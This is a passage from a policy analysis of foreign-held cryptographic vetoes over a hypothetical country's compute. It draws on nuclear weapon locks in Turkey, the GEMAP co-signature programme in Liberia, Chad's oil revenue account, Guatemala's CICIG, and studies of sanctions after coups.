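American officials feared that an ally might seize a nuclear weapon even before the locks existed. The United States began sending nuclear weapons to Turkey in 1959, and Turkish officers overthrew their government the following year. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, visited storage sites in Europe in 1960 and warned that leaders of an army coup might take poorly protected weapons and use them to threaten rival forces or the government. They called this "a real threat in Turkey" and said that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander, had twice almost ordered the weapons out during the coup. Norstad replied that there had only been a routine review of the evacuation plans.

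The committee's staff also feared that citizens of a host country might take weapons from their American custodians and use them against an enemy. The United States always had custody on paper, but the committee considered this "fictional", according to a summary of its study in the National Security Archive. One reason was that an American guard beside a loaded foreign aircraft had limited means of stopping the pilot. NATO kept bombs attached to allied aircraft on alert so that it could respond to an attack within minutes, as documents reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* explain.

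A coded lock could keep the weapons ready without relying entirely on the guard. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into the idea in 1960, and later recommended electronic devices to improve custody and command. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy them for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records. The order covered American forces' weapons as well as those of allies, so an ally could not say that the locks applied only to foreigners. The official aims, quoted in a 2020 National Security Archive briefing, included preventing "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

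Some American officials also worried about what a future host government might do. In 1959 Henry Owen of the State Department opposed sending Jupiter missiles to Turkey, because the United States could not easily take them back "if an irresponsible Turkish government came to power". The United States sent them anyway. In 1961 another senior official asked the Pentagon to make sure that Turkey could not use the missiles without American cooperation. The Pentagon probably responded with the two-key system it was already applying to Jupiters in Italy, under which neither the United States nor the host could launch alone.

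Launching a two-key missile required both keys, and a foreign state held one of them. Turkey accepted this and even opposed cancelling the deployment, which is decent evidence that a host will sometimes agree to a foreign veto over equipment on its own soil. But Turkey was getting a missile it could not otherwise have had, and the veto took away nothing it already possessed. Norland might similarly accept locks on chips it couldn't get elsewhere, but it would have much less reason to accept them on chips it already owned.

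### Cyprus, 1974 and 1975

In July 1974 the junta that ruled Greece organised a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. Greece and Turkey, both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil, came close to war. *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, an official history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, records that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave an order concerning aircraft in both countries and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. The order itself is redacted, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told his British counterpart during the crisis that "nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey had been secured", according to the National Security Archive. Schlesinger most likely had the warheads taken off the aircraft and missiles. If so, the United States did not want to rely on locks alone when its hosts might fight each other.

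Schlesinger also heard reports that the Turks were not cooperating fully. We do not know how serious this was, but the reports suggest that even a custodian with its own guards may need the host's help in a crisis. On 21 July Washington gave both governments twelve hours to accept a ceasefire and told them what would happen if they refused. Both complied. The censor has also removed the threat, so we don't know whether it involved the nuclear weapons, and we can't tell from this episode whether a foreign custodian gains leverage from them.

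The crisis also brought down the Greek junta, which had ruled since 1967. The junta fell because it failed in Cyprus, and no published account attributes its fall to American custody of the warheads. The United States had supported the junta for strategic reasons. Whether foreign governments generally act against friendly rulers is a question for statistical studies.

Turkey reacted more sharply when Congress stopped military aid in February 1975 because Turkey had used American weapons in its invasion of Cyprus. It closed most American installations on its territory, though not Incirlik, which had a NATO mission. That August, President Ford discussed the nuclear weapons in Turkey with Schlesinger and General George Brown. Brown said that "a couple of Turks" had wandered into areas that were presumably the storage sites. The American officer in charge was free to open fire if he could not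 reach anyone outside, and Brown wanted to limit that permission to obvious raids. Schlesinger, evidently hoping to avoid a confrontation, suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then removing the weapons.

Turkey responded to the embargo by taking over other American facilities but left the nuclear weapons alone. It restored American access to those facilities after Congress lifted the embargo in 1978. The locks may be part of why Turkey left the weapons alone, but so may the guards, the NATO mission, or Turkey's desire to regain American aid and avoid becoming an enemy of the United States.

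Turkey went through crises in 1960, 1974, 1975 and 2016 without any recorded attempt to seize an American nuclear weapon. This is a very small sample. If each crisis had an independent 30% chance of an attempt, all four would still pass without one about 24% of the time. The United States would also have good reasons to keep an attempt secret. In 1960 there were no coded locks (PALs) yet, so something else must explain why nobody seized a weapon that year.

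### Bombs and data centres

The biggest difference between a B61 and a data centre is that Turkey did not need the bombs day to day. By 2016 they were for American aircraft, which would have had to fly in to collect them. A host loses nothing when something it isn't using is locked, so it has little reason to break the lock or build a replacement. If the foreign keyholders let Norland's licence lapse, its hospitals, banks and ministries might notice within hours, and the president would have a motive to seize the data centre and a popular excuse for doing so.

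The keyholder's task is also harder with compute. A permissive action link (PAL) stays locked unless someone releases the code, and in peacetime nobody has to. The American government has never had to refuse a routine Turkish request to arm a bomb. Norland's keyholders would approve renewal after renewal, perhaps for years, and then have to refuse one in a crisis. The long record of PALs provides almost no evidence about whether they would refuse.

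The keyholders would also have no guards at the data centre. At Incirlik the lock delays a thief until armed Americans can arrive, and anyone who attacked the site would be attacking the United States. The chip locks in the engineering studies have no such force behind them. A lock that holds for two months may give troops enough time to find a stolen bomb, but that delay would matter little to a president who expects to need his compute for five years. Posting foreign soldiers at the data centre would help, but it would be a far greater intrusion than a cryptographic key, and the president could take the soldiers hostage, which he could not do to keyholders who stayed at home.

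The United States could also take its bombs back, at least in calm times and with Turkey's permission. But Norland's chips would normally belong to someone in Norland, and foreign governments could hardly remove a data centre because they had come to distrust Norland's president. They would have only the lock and whatever trade or diplomatic pressure they could apply.

In two respects, though, chips are easier to protect with a lock than bombs are. One stolen bomb could kill a great many people, so protection at Incirlik has to work for every weapon. A president who unlocked a few dozen chips would gain very little, and the veto could still succeed if most of the rest stayed locked. The host would also gain less from isolating the site. Turkey could put pressure on the Americans at Incirlik by cutting the electricity and closing the airspace, but if Norland cut the power to its own data centre,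 it would shut down the chips, which is what the keyholders' veto is meant to do.

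## Foreign officials with binding powers inside a government

A foreign official who can stop something the government uses every day is a closer comparison with a veto over compute than the American bombs at Incirlik. Liberia gave foreigners a part in government spending, Chad in oil revenue and Guatemala in criminal investigation. These are central functions of the state, and each country later took its function back, in quite different ways. The cases are well known and were picked because the foreigners had unusual powers, so they can illustrate how such arrangements work and break down, but not how often they succeed.

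### Liberia's second signature

Liberia's civil war ended in 2003 and left a transitional government that donors soon distrusted. Gilpin and Hsu (2008), in *Is Liberia's Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program a "Necessary Intrusion?"*, describe how the donors put pressure on it. An audit paid for by the European Commission exposed mismanagement in state companies, West African investigators looked into corruption in the office of the government's chairman, Gyude Bryant, and major donors threatened to withdraw all support. Bryant angrily rejected the donors' plan, but his government later signed it, as Agence France-Presse's *Liberia obeys donors and renounces thieving* (2005) reported. Gilpin and Hsu date the signing to 9 September 2005, while the news agency's account implies 13 September. According to Voice of America, the agreement allowed for renegotiation after 36 months.

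The Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP) placed foreign financial experts in selected Liberian ministries, agencies and state companies, where nobody could spend money without their signature. Liberia's head of state chaired the committee that supervised them, with the American ambassador as deputy. Early drafts also proposed foreign judges, but Liberia's constitution bars foreign lawyers from practising there and treats the courts as sovereign.

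*Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* (Cohen, Mohan and colleagues, 2010) describes how the controls worked at the ports authority, the main airport, the forestry authority and the petroleum refining company. To pay a supplier, staff at the ports authority prepared a voucher and showed that the goods had arrived, that the budget covered them and that a certifying officer had approved the expense. The foreign controller checked the papers and either signed or refused. Both sides had to approve each payment (a 2-of-2 quorum), so either could block it. The controller later compared the bank statement with the approved payments to catch duplicates.

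The controllers thought the signature mattered less than the changes it let them make. They cut petty cash and stopped paying staff in banknotes, which made it harder to keep invented workers on the payroll. They also wrote manuals for purchasing and accounts, and officials who ignored them risked having their payments refused.

Before the programme had much of a record, the article *Soft interventionism in Liberia* asked what would happen when one of the experts refused to sign. In the state companies, refusals led to fights with the managing directors, some of whom were powerful enough to get the controller replaced. More often, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who became president in January 2006, backed the controllers. The manager then moved to another job, or the manager and controller both left so that neither lost face. The experts the Reagan administration sent to oversee Liberia's finances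 in the 1980s had lacked this support, and Samuel Doe's regime made fools of them, according to the same article.

The results under Sirleaf were fairly good. Cohen and colleagues report that revenue rose by 37% in the first year, which they credit to a new system for paying taxes through banks. The government also presented its budget on time two years running, for the first time in decades. Liberia moved from 150th of 180 countries in 2007 to 97th in 2009 on Transparency International's index of perceived corruption, though the evaluators distrust the later ranking because it draws on fewer surveys. They concluded that GEMAP had worked and that the power to co-sign was important to its success, although corruption remained.

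Cohen and colleagues wrote for USAID, the American aid agency, and covered only its part of the programme. Liberia's finance minister, Antoinette Sayeh, said in 2008 that it was hard to separate GEMAP's effects from those of the government's own reforms. Eric Nelson, who had helped negotiate the agreement, doubted that the results would have been as good if the government of 2005 had stayed in power.

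The controllers were not always reliable either. The controller at the petroleum company took a potential local software dealer with him to a training course in South Africa, and left Liberia before his contract ended to avoid possible charges. Even an honest controller could miss a fraud, because a false voucher could have all the right documents and signatures.

Members of the transitional government had presented the whole dispute in the media as one about sovereignty, which surprised the negotiators. Even after that government left office, many Liberians continued to think that foreigners had imposed the programme. Sirleaf responded by calling GEMAP a "necessary intrusion" in her inaugural speech and promising to make it unnecessary within a reasonable time.

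In September and October 2009 the foreign controllers handed their signing power to Liberians. Six months later Cohen and colleagues found that the new controllers were still following the procedures, although the forestry authority was slow to deposit its money and there were signs of corrupt purchasing at the ports. The rest of the programme was due to end in August 2010. USAID followed it with a five-year, $45 million programme to strengthen the public sector, described in the Addis Tax Initiative's *Governance and Economic Management Support (GEMS)*.

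Liberia had strong reasons to cooperate until the handover. It received $408 million in aid in 2009, while its government's total income for the 2008–09 budget year, including grants, was about $235 million. It was also waiting for debt relief that would cut its foreign debt from $4.1 billion to $135 million.

GEMAP is decent evidence that foreigners can hold a veto over daily business without halting it. It is much weaker evidence that they could restrain a president, because the president protected them. If Sirleaf had wanted to use the ports' money to stay in power illegitimately, the controllers would have had to refuse her while relying on her to keep their jobs.

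### Oil money in Chad

Landlocked Chad needed a pipeline through Cameroon to export its oil. The World Bank's lending arms eventually provided only about 5% of the cost, but the oil companies, led by ExxonMobil, had said they would go ahead only with an international development agency as a partner. This allowed the Bank to ask for a great deal in return, and *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, 2009) describes what it obtained.

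A law that Chad passed in 1999 required oil companies to pay the country's royalties and dividends into an escrow account in London. Ten per cent would go into a fund for future generations, and most of the rest to "priority sectors" such as health, education and roads. A committee of nine, four from civil society, had to endorse the spending but could not enforce its decisions. World Bank staff and consultants had largely designed this system. President Idriss Déby publicly supported it at every opportunity, and the evaluators saw nothing more the Bank could have done to test his sincerity before the money arrived.

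An early warning came in 2000, when the government spent much of a $25 million bonus from the oil companies on military equipment. The bonus fell outside the agreement, so the Bank had no formal grounds for complaint.

Oil exports began in October 2003, more than a year early. The Bank had assumed a price of about $15 a barrel, but from 2004 to 2007 the price averaged $65. Chad's government earned almost $4.4 billion from oil between 2003 and 2008, about seventeen times the projection.

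In 2005 Chad's government asked the Bank to agree to a looser law, and the Bank urged it to give the existing one time to work. Chad changed the law anyway on 29 December, abolishing the fund for future generations, using the $36 million in it to cover a deficit, and adding security, justice and territorial administration to the priority sectors. The economics minister, Mahamat Ali Hassan, said Chad needed more flexibility to reduce poverty efficiently, according to GlobalCapital's *World Bank suspends Chad loans*, while critics expected the government to buy arms.

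The Bank responded on 6 January 2006 by suspending about $124 million in payments still due to Chad (Bretton Woods Project, *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad*, 2006) and freezing the government's withdrawals from the London account. Déby's soldiers could not reach London, but the oil and the companies' wells were in Chad. At the government's request, the companies stopped paying into the account for a time, with a waiver from the Bank and from the European Investment Bank, another lender. One person interviewed by the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group said that "the revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper". The Group also mentions unconfirmed reports that the government had threatened to nationalise the companies' assets.

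The two sides reached an interim agreement that spring and a fuller one on 14 July. Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget, not counting security, on the priority sectors. On paper this was stricter than the old rule, which covered only oil income. But the Bank accepted the end of the fund for future generations and lifted the freeze. The evaluators thought the new promise had little chance of success because enforcement was so weak. GlobalCapital's *no oil on troubled waters* reported campaign groups' objection that the deal did not repair the damage Chad had already done.

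In 2007 Chad spent only about 58% of its budget on the priority sectors, mainly because military spending had risen sharply. In August 2008 the Bank asked it to repay its outstanding oil loans early. Chad paid the full $65.7 million on 5 September, which ended the Bank's lending to the oil sector. The government called the Bank's behaviour unwarranted, arguing that rebel attacks in early 2008 had upset its plans and that the Bank had not waited for the final 2007 spending figures.

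Chad's new income removed most of the Bank's leverage. In 2000 the government's entire revenue was about $112 million, less than the sum that the Bank suspended six years later. By 2008 revenue was over $2 billion, and the same sum would have been about 6% of it. The loans that Chad repaid that September equaled about two weeks of its oil income. In the model of the host's choice between submitting and seizing, Chad now had less to lose by defying the Bank and more to gain.

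Chad also used the money from its oil, the asset under outside control, to pay for its independence from the people controlling it. The same could easily happen with compute. If locked chips make Norland rich, it can afford engineers, unlocked hardware and new allies, so the veto will weaken fastest in the country where the chips have been most useful.

Déby was meanwhile extending his rule. A referendum in 2005 removed the limit on presidential terms, and he won a third term in 2006 in an election the opposition boycotted. The Bank's dispute with him was about the revenue law, and it signed the July agreement with him that year. A body with the power to refuse may use it only for the breach it was set up to watch. Norland's keyholders may likewise go on signing while the president abolishes elections if their agreement mentions only the misuse of chips.

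The evaluators, who work for the Bank but independently of its managers, still thought its involvement had led to more spending on the priority sectors and better protection of people and the environment than Chad would otherwise have had. They blamed the overall failure mainly on the government's lack of commitment, while the government blamed its security problems. Rebels did attack the capital in 2006 and 2008, so both explanations are probably partly right.

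### Guatemala's commission against impunity

The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG, from its Spanish initials) had far less formal power than the controllers in Liberia, but did more damage to powerful people. The government and the United Nations agreed in December 2006 to create it, and it started work in September 2007 after Guatemala's Congress approved the agreement. An earlier plan would have let foreigners prosecute on their own, but Guatemala's Constitutional Court objected in 2004 because the constitution reserves prosecution for the country's own public prosecutors.

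CICIG could investigate and join cases alongside Guatemalan prosecutors, but it could not block an act of government or put anyone on trial by itself. Foreign donors paid for it, with the United States among the largest. Its mandate lasted two years at a time, and the government had to agree to each extension.

In April 2015 CICIG and Guatemala's public prosecutors exposed a customs fraud that reached the highest levels of the government. President Otto Pérez Molina had been reluctant to extend CICIG's mandate, but within days, under pressure from the United States, he asked for an extension. Large protests followed, and the vice-president resigned in May. In early September Congress lifted the president's immunity, he resigned, and a judge jailed him pending trial. CICIG's foreign staff had supplied evidence and expertise, but Guatemalan institutions made every binding decision.

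His successor, Jimmy Morales, had campaigned as an honest outsider, and extended the mandate to September 2019. CICIG and the prosecutors then brought a case against his son and brother, and in August 2017 they asked for his own immunity to be lifted over his campaign's financing. Two days later he declared the commission's head, the Colombian lawyer Iván Velásquez, *persona non grata* and ordered him out of the country. The Constitutional Court blocked the order, and Velásquez stayed. Congress voted to keep the president's immunity.

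Morales tried again a year later. On 31 August 2018, flanked by military and police officers, he announced that he would not renew the mandate, while military vehicles drove past the commission's headquarters. A few days later the government barred Velásquez, who was out of the country, from returning. The Constitutional Court ordered it to let the commissioner in, but he never returned and had to run the commission from abroad. In January 2019 the government declared the agreement over with immediate effect. The court suspended that decision too, so CICIG legally remained in place until its mandate ran out on 3 September 2019, though many of its foreign staff were gone.

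The court could hold Morales to the agreement he had extended, though he partly ignored it, but it did not make him sign another. The United Nations rejected the attempt to end the agreement early and kept Velásquez as commissioner. European donors continued to support him.

The United States had defended Velásquez in 2017, but its public response to the events of 2018 was muted. By then Senator Marco Rubio had held up $6 million in American funding for CICIG over claims that Russia had manipulated one of its cases. Guatemala had also followed the United States in moving its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. Some observers think this move won Morales protection in Washington. The timing is consistent with that view but does not prove it.

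### How hosts took the power back

| | Liberia | Chad | Guatemala |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the foreigners got consent | Donors threatened to end all support | The Bank made it a condition of backing the pipeline | The government agreed a treaty with the UN, and Congress approved it |
| What they could block | Payments in selected bodies | Withdrawals from the London account, and the Bank's own lending | Nothing alone |
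| What the host still needed | Aid and debt relief | Very little after the oil boom | Good relations with foreign governments, more than the commission itself |
| Who defended them | The president | The Bank and other donors | The Constitutional Court, prosecutors, protesters and the UN |
| How long the power lasted | About three and a half years | Just over two years of oil exports under the original law, and under five in all | Twelve years |
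| How it ended | Planned handover | Change of law, then early repayment | The president let the mandate expire |

None of these governments had to take a building by force. Chad amended a statute and redirected some payments, and Guatemala used its border controls and waited for the mandate to expire. The president of Norland would probably also start with the law, for example by cancelling the agreement with the keyholders and ordering the data centre's operator to accept licences from a national agency. The companies in Chad could obey such an order because they handled the money. The operator of a locked data centre could not obey it as long as the lock held, which is a real advantage of a cryptographic veto over the three arrangements here.

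The end of CICIG suggests a weakness that a lock alone would not fix. CICIG's mandate worked like an expiring licence, but the host controlled its renewal, so Morales had only to wait. A foreign-held veto would presumably also rest on a treaty, and treaties often have an end date or let a party withdraw. If the keyholders had to install a domestic replacement for their keys on the day the treaty ended, a patient president could get rid of the veto without breaking anything. If the chips still required foreign signatures after Norland had lawfully left the treaty, the veto would be much stronger, but far fewer governments would agree to it.

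Host governments also targeted individual officials. Managing directors in Liberia got some controllers replaced, and Morales barred Velásquez from Guatemala and asked the United Nations for a different commissioner. Exclusion hampers investigators, who have to meet witnesses, and controllers, who have to read vouchers. It would matter less to a keyholder abroad. But a president might still demand a more agreeable keyholder, and a foreign government that wanted to end the dispute might agree.

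Domestic support made a large difference in two of the cases. Sirleaf's backing usually decided disputes in the controllers' favour, and Guatemala's Constitutional Court kept CICIG in the country for two more years after Morales tried to expel Velásquez, although it could not get Velásquez back in once he was barred. Chad's parliament passed the change that the Bank opposed, and no institution there was both willing and able to stop it. A court ruling would not lock or unlock any of Norland's chips, but if Norland's supreme court had already found that the president was acting illegally, foreign keyholders could cite its judgment as grounds for refusing to sign, and he would find it harder to describe their refusal as an attack on the country.

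## Statistical studies of whether foreign states act against a friendly government

Unlike Liberia's foreign controllers, who needed the president's backing to refuse a payment, keyholders abroad could refuse Norland's president without anyone's help. They may not want to, though, especially if he is an ally. In the bargaining model, his decision depended heavily on the chance that they would refuse. Nobody can measure that chance directly, because no keyholder has yet had to make the choice. But political scientists have counted sanctions, aid cuts and public statements after coups, and these counts give some idea of how often governments act against their friends.

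### Whom Western governments punish

*Not all dictators are equal* (Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman, 2015) studies the sanctions that the United States and the European Union imposed on authoritarian states between 1990 and 2010 to promote democracy. Von Soest and Wahman report in a summary for Good Authority, a political science site, that the overthrow of an elected leader raises the probability of a Western sanction in any given year by 50 percentage points, and that fraudulent elections raise it by less. Governments that attract more foreign investment and follow a more pro-Western foreign policy are significantly less likely to face sanctions. For example, Zimbabwe was sanctioned after its fraudulent election of 2002, but Egypt was not sanctioned after Hosni Mubarak's landslides in the 1990s.

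The article also finds that poverty and political alignment matter most when the offence is weaker, such as a disputed election. Friendship with the West therefore seems to protect a president who rigs a vote better than it protects a general who leads a military coup. This is a problem for a veto aimed at executive coups, which often consist of weaker offences.

*Are All Dictators Equal?* (von Soest and Wahman, 2013), an earlier version of the study, covers about 2,080 country-years (one country in one year). It uses logistic regression, which estimates how various factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The United States had democracy sanctions in place in 267 of the country-years, or about 13%, and the European Union in 167, or about 8%.

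In this version, some ties to the West made sanctions more likely. The estimated probability of American sanctions was almost 10 percentage points higher for the countries that shared the most international organisations with the United States than for those that shared the fewest. Countries that received more American aid were also more likely to face sanctions. Von Soest and Wahman suggest that such countries are easier to hurt, and that Western leaders face criticism at home if they ignore abuses by an official ally. When a colonel overthrew Niger's elected government in 1996, France was funding almost half of the country's budget. France nonetheless led the European response, and the EU suspended all aid except humanitarian assistance.

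Governments thus seem more willing to punish a friendly state that depends on them than one whose help they need. Norland's president might well face a refusal if his country depended on its keyholders for aid and chips. A refusal would be less likely if the keyholders' own companies ran their models in Norland's data centre.

The size of these effects is quite uncertain. Going from the lowest to the highest level of foreign investment in the data cuts the estimated probability of American sanctions by 29 percentage points, but a more ordinary difference of one standard deviation cuts it by less than half a point. The data also leave out most democracies, because a country normally enters only once its score has fallen below 7.5 on a ten-point scale of democracy. Norland would therefore probably be missing for the first years of an executive coup. The data may understate how willing governments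 are to act, because no sanction is recorded when an ally backs down after a private warning. *Foreign Aid Withdrawals and Suspensions*, a review of research on aid cuts, concludes that scholars still have much to learn about how donors make these decisions.

### Condemnation and its effects

Shannon reports more hopeful findings in *The International Community's Reaction to Coups* (2015). Coups against democracies and in wealthy countries draw more reaction from abroad, while coups in oil-rich or heavily trading countries do not. She concludes that outsiders respond more to norms than to material interests, the two motives the article tries to distinguish. Her collaborator Clayton Thyne said, in reply to a reader of The Monkey Cage's *What Can Research on Coups Tell Us About Egypt?* (2013), that they had coded the responses to fewer than 300 coups.

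Shannon's results do not necessarily contradict those of von Soest and Wahman, because a reaction can be as little as a statement. A foreign ministry loses almost nothing by condemning a coup in a rich country, but imposing sanctions on that country might hurt exporters at home. Refusing to sign a licence for Norland's compute would have consequences much more like those of a sanction.

Foreign reactions do appear to affect how long a new regime lasts. *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) argues that negative reactions shorten the rule of leaders who come to power in coups, and finds that international responses strongly influence a leader's tenure, especially when they come from powerful actors. It also finds tentative evidence that reactions by states mattered most during the Cold War and reactions by international organisations afterwards. Some of the apparent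 effect may be due to selection, because von Soest and Wahman found that Western governments prefer to sanction regimes that already look vulnerable. Regimes that were about to fall anyway would then attract more condemnation, and their fall would be partly misattributed to it.

*Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization*, by Chacha and Powell, discusses a related argument by Marinov and Goemans (2014) that a coup can open the way to democracy. The argument relies on outsiders having enough leverage to make the new rulers give up power. Since the Cold War, the countries most dependent on Western aid have been the first to hold competitive elections after a coup. There was no such relationship between 1960 and 1990, so dependence alone was not enough, and Western governments presumably also had to want elections.

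Lendzoumbou (2025) studied 35 coups in 19 African countries between 1990 and 2023 and argues that aid sanctions have become less effective at restoring constitutional order. Their impact depends partly on whether Western donors and regional organisations agree, and on how united and popular the junta is. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why aren’t sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* describes how measures by the West African bloc ECOWAS turned people in Mali, Guinea and Niger against the bloc and made it easier for them to support the plotters out of nationalism.

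In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Aya and Tucker (2026) estimate that a coup can cut economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the year it happens, and find that sanctions are an important reason in many cases. If a refusal closed Norland's hospitals, the president could expect a similar wave of nationalism, probably much sooner.

### When the leader is already in office

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne maintain a standard data set on coups, which counts only attempts "to unseat the sitting executive". It therefore excludes cases in which a president abolishes the legislature, so research built on such data can't show how foreign states react to them.

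Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, defined as rapid and illegal power grabs by national leaders already in office, and distinguishes them from slower takeovers. *Incumbent takeovers* counts more broadly and finds 495 cases, involving 279 leaders in 132 countries, between 1918 and 2019. Both mainly record what leaders did. There still seems to be no good cross-national estimate of how foreign reactions to self-coups compare with reactions to military coups.

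*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a thesis with data on self-coups from 1945 to 2024, provides an indirect comparison. Leaders who took office through a coup had significantly shorter tenures than leaders who extended their power through a self-coup. Weaker foreign pressure on self-coup leaders might be part of the reason, but a leader already in office also starts with control of the police and the budget.

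For gradual erosion, the closest study is *Countering autocratization from the outside* (Corda and Cassani, 2026), which used regressions to examine episodes of declining democracy in Africa between 2000 and 2023. Neither sanctions nor increased aid to democratic institutions had a significant effect alone. When donors combined sanctions with a substantial increase in aid, decline tended to slow or even reverse. Corda and Cassani's explanation is that sanctions weaken the leader but don't help the people resisting him, while aid does the reverse. A refusal to sign would presumably have the same weakness as a sanction, so keyholders might do better if their governments also supported Norland's courts, election officials and journalists.

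Their account of African decline includes military takeovers as well as slow erosion, and Africa receives an unusual amount of this pressure. Of the 180 democracy sanctions they count worldwide from 1990 to 2018, 104 were against African countries and only 18 against European ones. So there is very little evidence about how allies would treat a rich democracy whose president was gradually becoming a dictator.

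In Peru's self-coup of 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori, with the army's support, dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and dismantled the judiciary. The American law on coups did not require an aid cutoff, because it applies only when an elected head of government is deposed. According to von Soest and Wahman, the United States nevertheless froze $164 million of development aid, along with military assistance. Fujimori held elections for a constituent assembly that November and won another term in April 1995. There were signs of massive fraud, but the United States resumed development aid and military cooperation. It had reacted strongly when Fujimori closed Congress, but much less to how he later used his power. Its muted response when Guatemala's president ended CICIG's mandate fits the same pattern.

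Publicity may explain part of the difference. GIGA's *Not All Dictators Are Equal* (2015), a German research institute's summary of von Soest and Wahman's work, notes that dramatic events such as coups bring more media coverage and so more pressure for sanctions. A slow executive coup has fewer dramatic events for journalists to cover. The president also remains the recognised head of state, with ambassadors who can say that a court approved every step. If a foreign regulator refused to sign, it would in effect be ruling on Norland's constitution while its own government still dealt with the president as usual.

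### Egypt after July 2013

After huge protests, Egypt's army, under General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, removed President Mohamed Morsi, who had won a competitive election the year before, on 3 July 2013. Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, and the United States valued Egypt's peace treaty with Israel and its help against terrorism. Section 7008 of the annual American law on foreign aid bars most aid to a government after a military coup deposes an elected leader.

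The Clinton administration had invoked an earlier version of this rule, Section 508, three days after General Pervez Musharraf's coup in Pakistan in October 1999. Pakistan's long partnership with the United States did not prevent the aid cut. But the United States had already imposed sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear tests, and von Soest and Wahman note that it took no further steps to punish Musharraf.

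The United States had much more to lose in Egypt, and the Obama administration found a way round the law. On 26 July it announced that the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had taken place and that it would not do so. Without a finding of a coup, the restriction never took effect.

In August Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of Morsi's supporters in Cairo. On 9 October, 98 days after the coup, the United States announced that it would withhold fighter jets, attack helicopters, tank parts, missiles and $260 million in cash, but it continued to support counter-terrorism and border security. In January 2014 Congress allowed aid to Egypt despite the coup rule and made much of it conditional on official certifications, some of them about progress towards democracy. Sisi won the presidency in May with about 97% of the vote. In March 2015 Obama released the equipment still on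 hold but stopped letting Egypt order weapons on credit against future aid.

American leverage was limited in any case. Within days of the coup, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait promised Egypt $12 billion, about nine times its annual military aid from the United States. *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, a study of how outsiders influence countries after coups, raises the possibility that foreign signals do not affect the path of strategically important states like Egypt.

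The United States did act against a friendly government, but only partially, after three months, and for less than eighteen months. This case also involved a military coup, which the general announced on live television. The facts of an executive coup would usually be much less clear.

An analysis that Brewminate republished argues that sidestepping Section 7008 to keep flexibility with a close ally has made American statements about more recent coups unhelpfully vague. Powell and Ben Hammou, in *The International Community, Coups, and Electoral 'Attaboys'*, say that would-be plotters study recent precedents and carefully consider how foreigners will respond. A plotter in an important allied country would find the Egyptian precedent reassuring.

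### From sanctions to signatures

Under Section 7008, aid continued until an official declared that there had been a coup, so officials could keep it going by declaring nothing. With an expiring licence, the chips stop unless the foreign government formally approves the president's continued use of them. Ministers would find that approval harder to defend to voters than silence. This should make an ally more likely to refuse, though none of these studies tests it.

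In practice, however, the keyholders would have signed every month for years, and an official who wanted to stop might need a minister's permission, so signing would effectively be the default. The rule suggested earlier, of signing only if observers certify an election, would help. But Congress soon allowed the certifications for Egypt to be waived for reasons of national security, and the administration used that waiver in 2015. If a keyholder could sign Norland's licence under a similar waiver, it would probably do so if Norland were an important ally.

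Timing could also favour the president. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for American policymakers, warns that protecting American interests depends heavily on the early hours of a crisis. It says that reversing a coup often takes quick and decisive action, and that once the new leader is secure, policymakers have to choose between punishing him and staying on good terms with him. If Norland's next renewal is three weeks away, the president may already be secure by the time the keyholders face that choice.

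A licence that lasted only a day would make the keyholders decide while reports still conflict. If they sign whenever they are in doubt, the president gains by spreading confusion, but if they refuse, a false rumour could stop a country's compute. They could compromise by signing for a week instead of a month while they find out what has happened, but governments can take much longer than that to decide. A thirty-day licence would have come up for renewal three times before the United States held back Egypt's jets.

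Private keyholders might decide differently from the governments and international organisations in these studies, which have bases, arms sales and diplomatic relations to protect. A retired judge in Oslo has none of these and might refuse more readily. But she has no intelligence service to tell her what is happening in Norland, and less protection if the president threatens her relatives there. A company with customers in Norland would have a strong financial reason to sign, much as von Soest and Wahman expect exporters to lobby against sanctions. Private keyholders may also receive orders from their own governments.

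### Allies waiting for one another

Most quorums need more than one refusal to block a licence, so it matters whether allies act together. The percentages that von Soest and Wahman report imply that the United States and the EU both had democracy sanctions in place in about 104 of the roughly 330 country-years in which at least one of them did, or less than a third. In the main models, sanctions by one did not clearly make the other more likely to have them the following year.

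Allies might hesitate to block a power grab because one government's refusal may not change the result. In the invented example of five keys, two domestic keyholders always sign and three foreign governments decide whether to sign. Suppose that blocking the power grab is worth 10 to each foreign government, and that a government that refuses loses 4 in trade and goodwill, whether or not the others refuse. If the licence needs four signatures, one government's refusal changes the result only when exactly one of the other two also refuses. If each of those two refuses independently with probability r, the chance of that is 2r(1 − r), so refusing is worthwhile when 10 × 2r(1 − r) > 4.

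| Signatures needed (of 5) | Foreign refusals needed to block | A government gains by refusing if it expects each of the others to refuse with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | above 63% |
| 4 | 2 | between 28% and 72% |
| 5 | 1 | below 37% |

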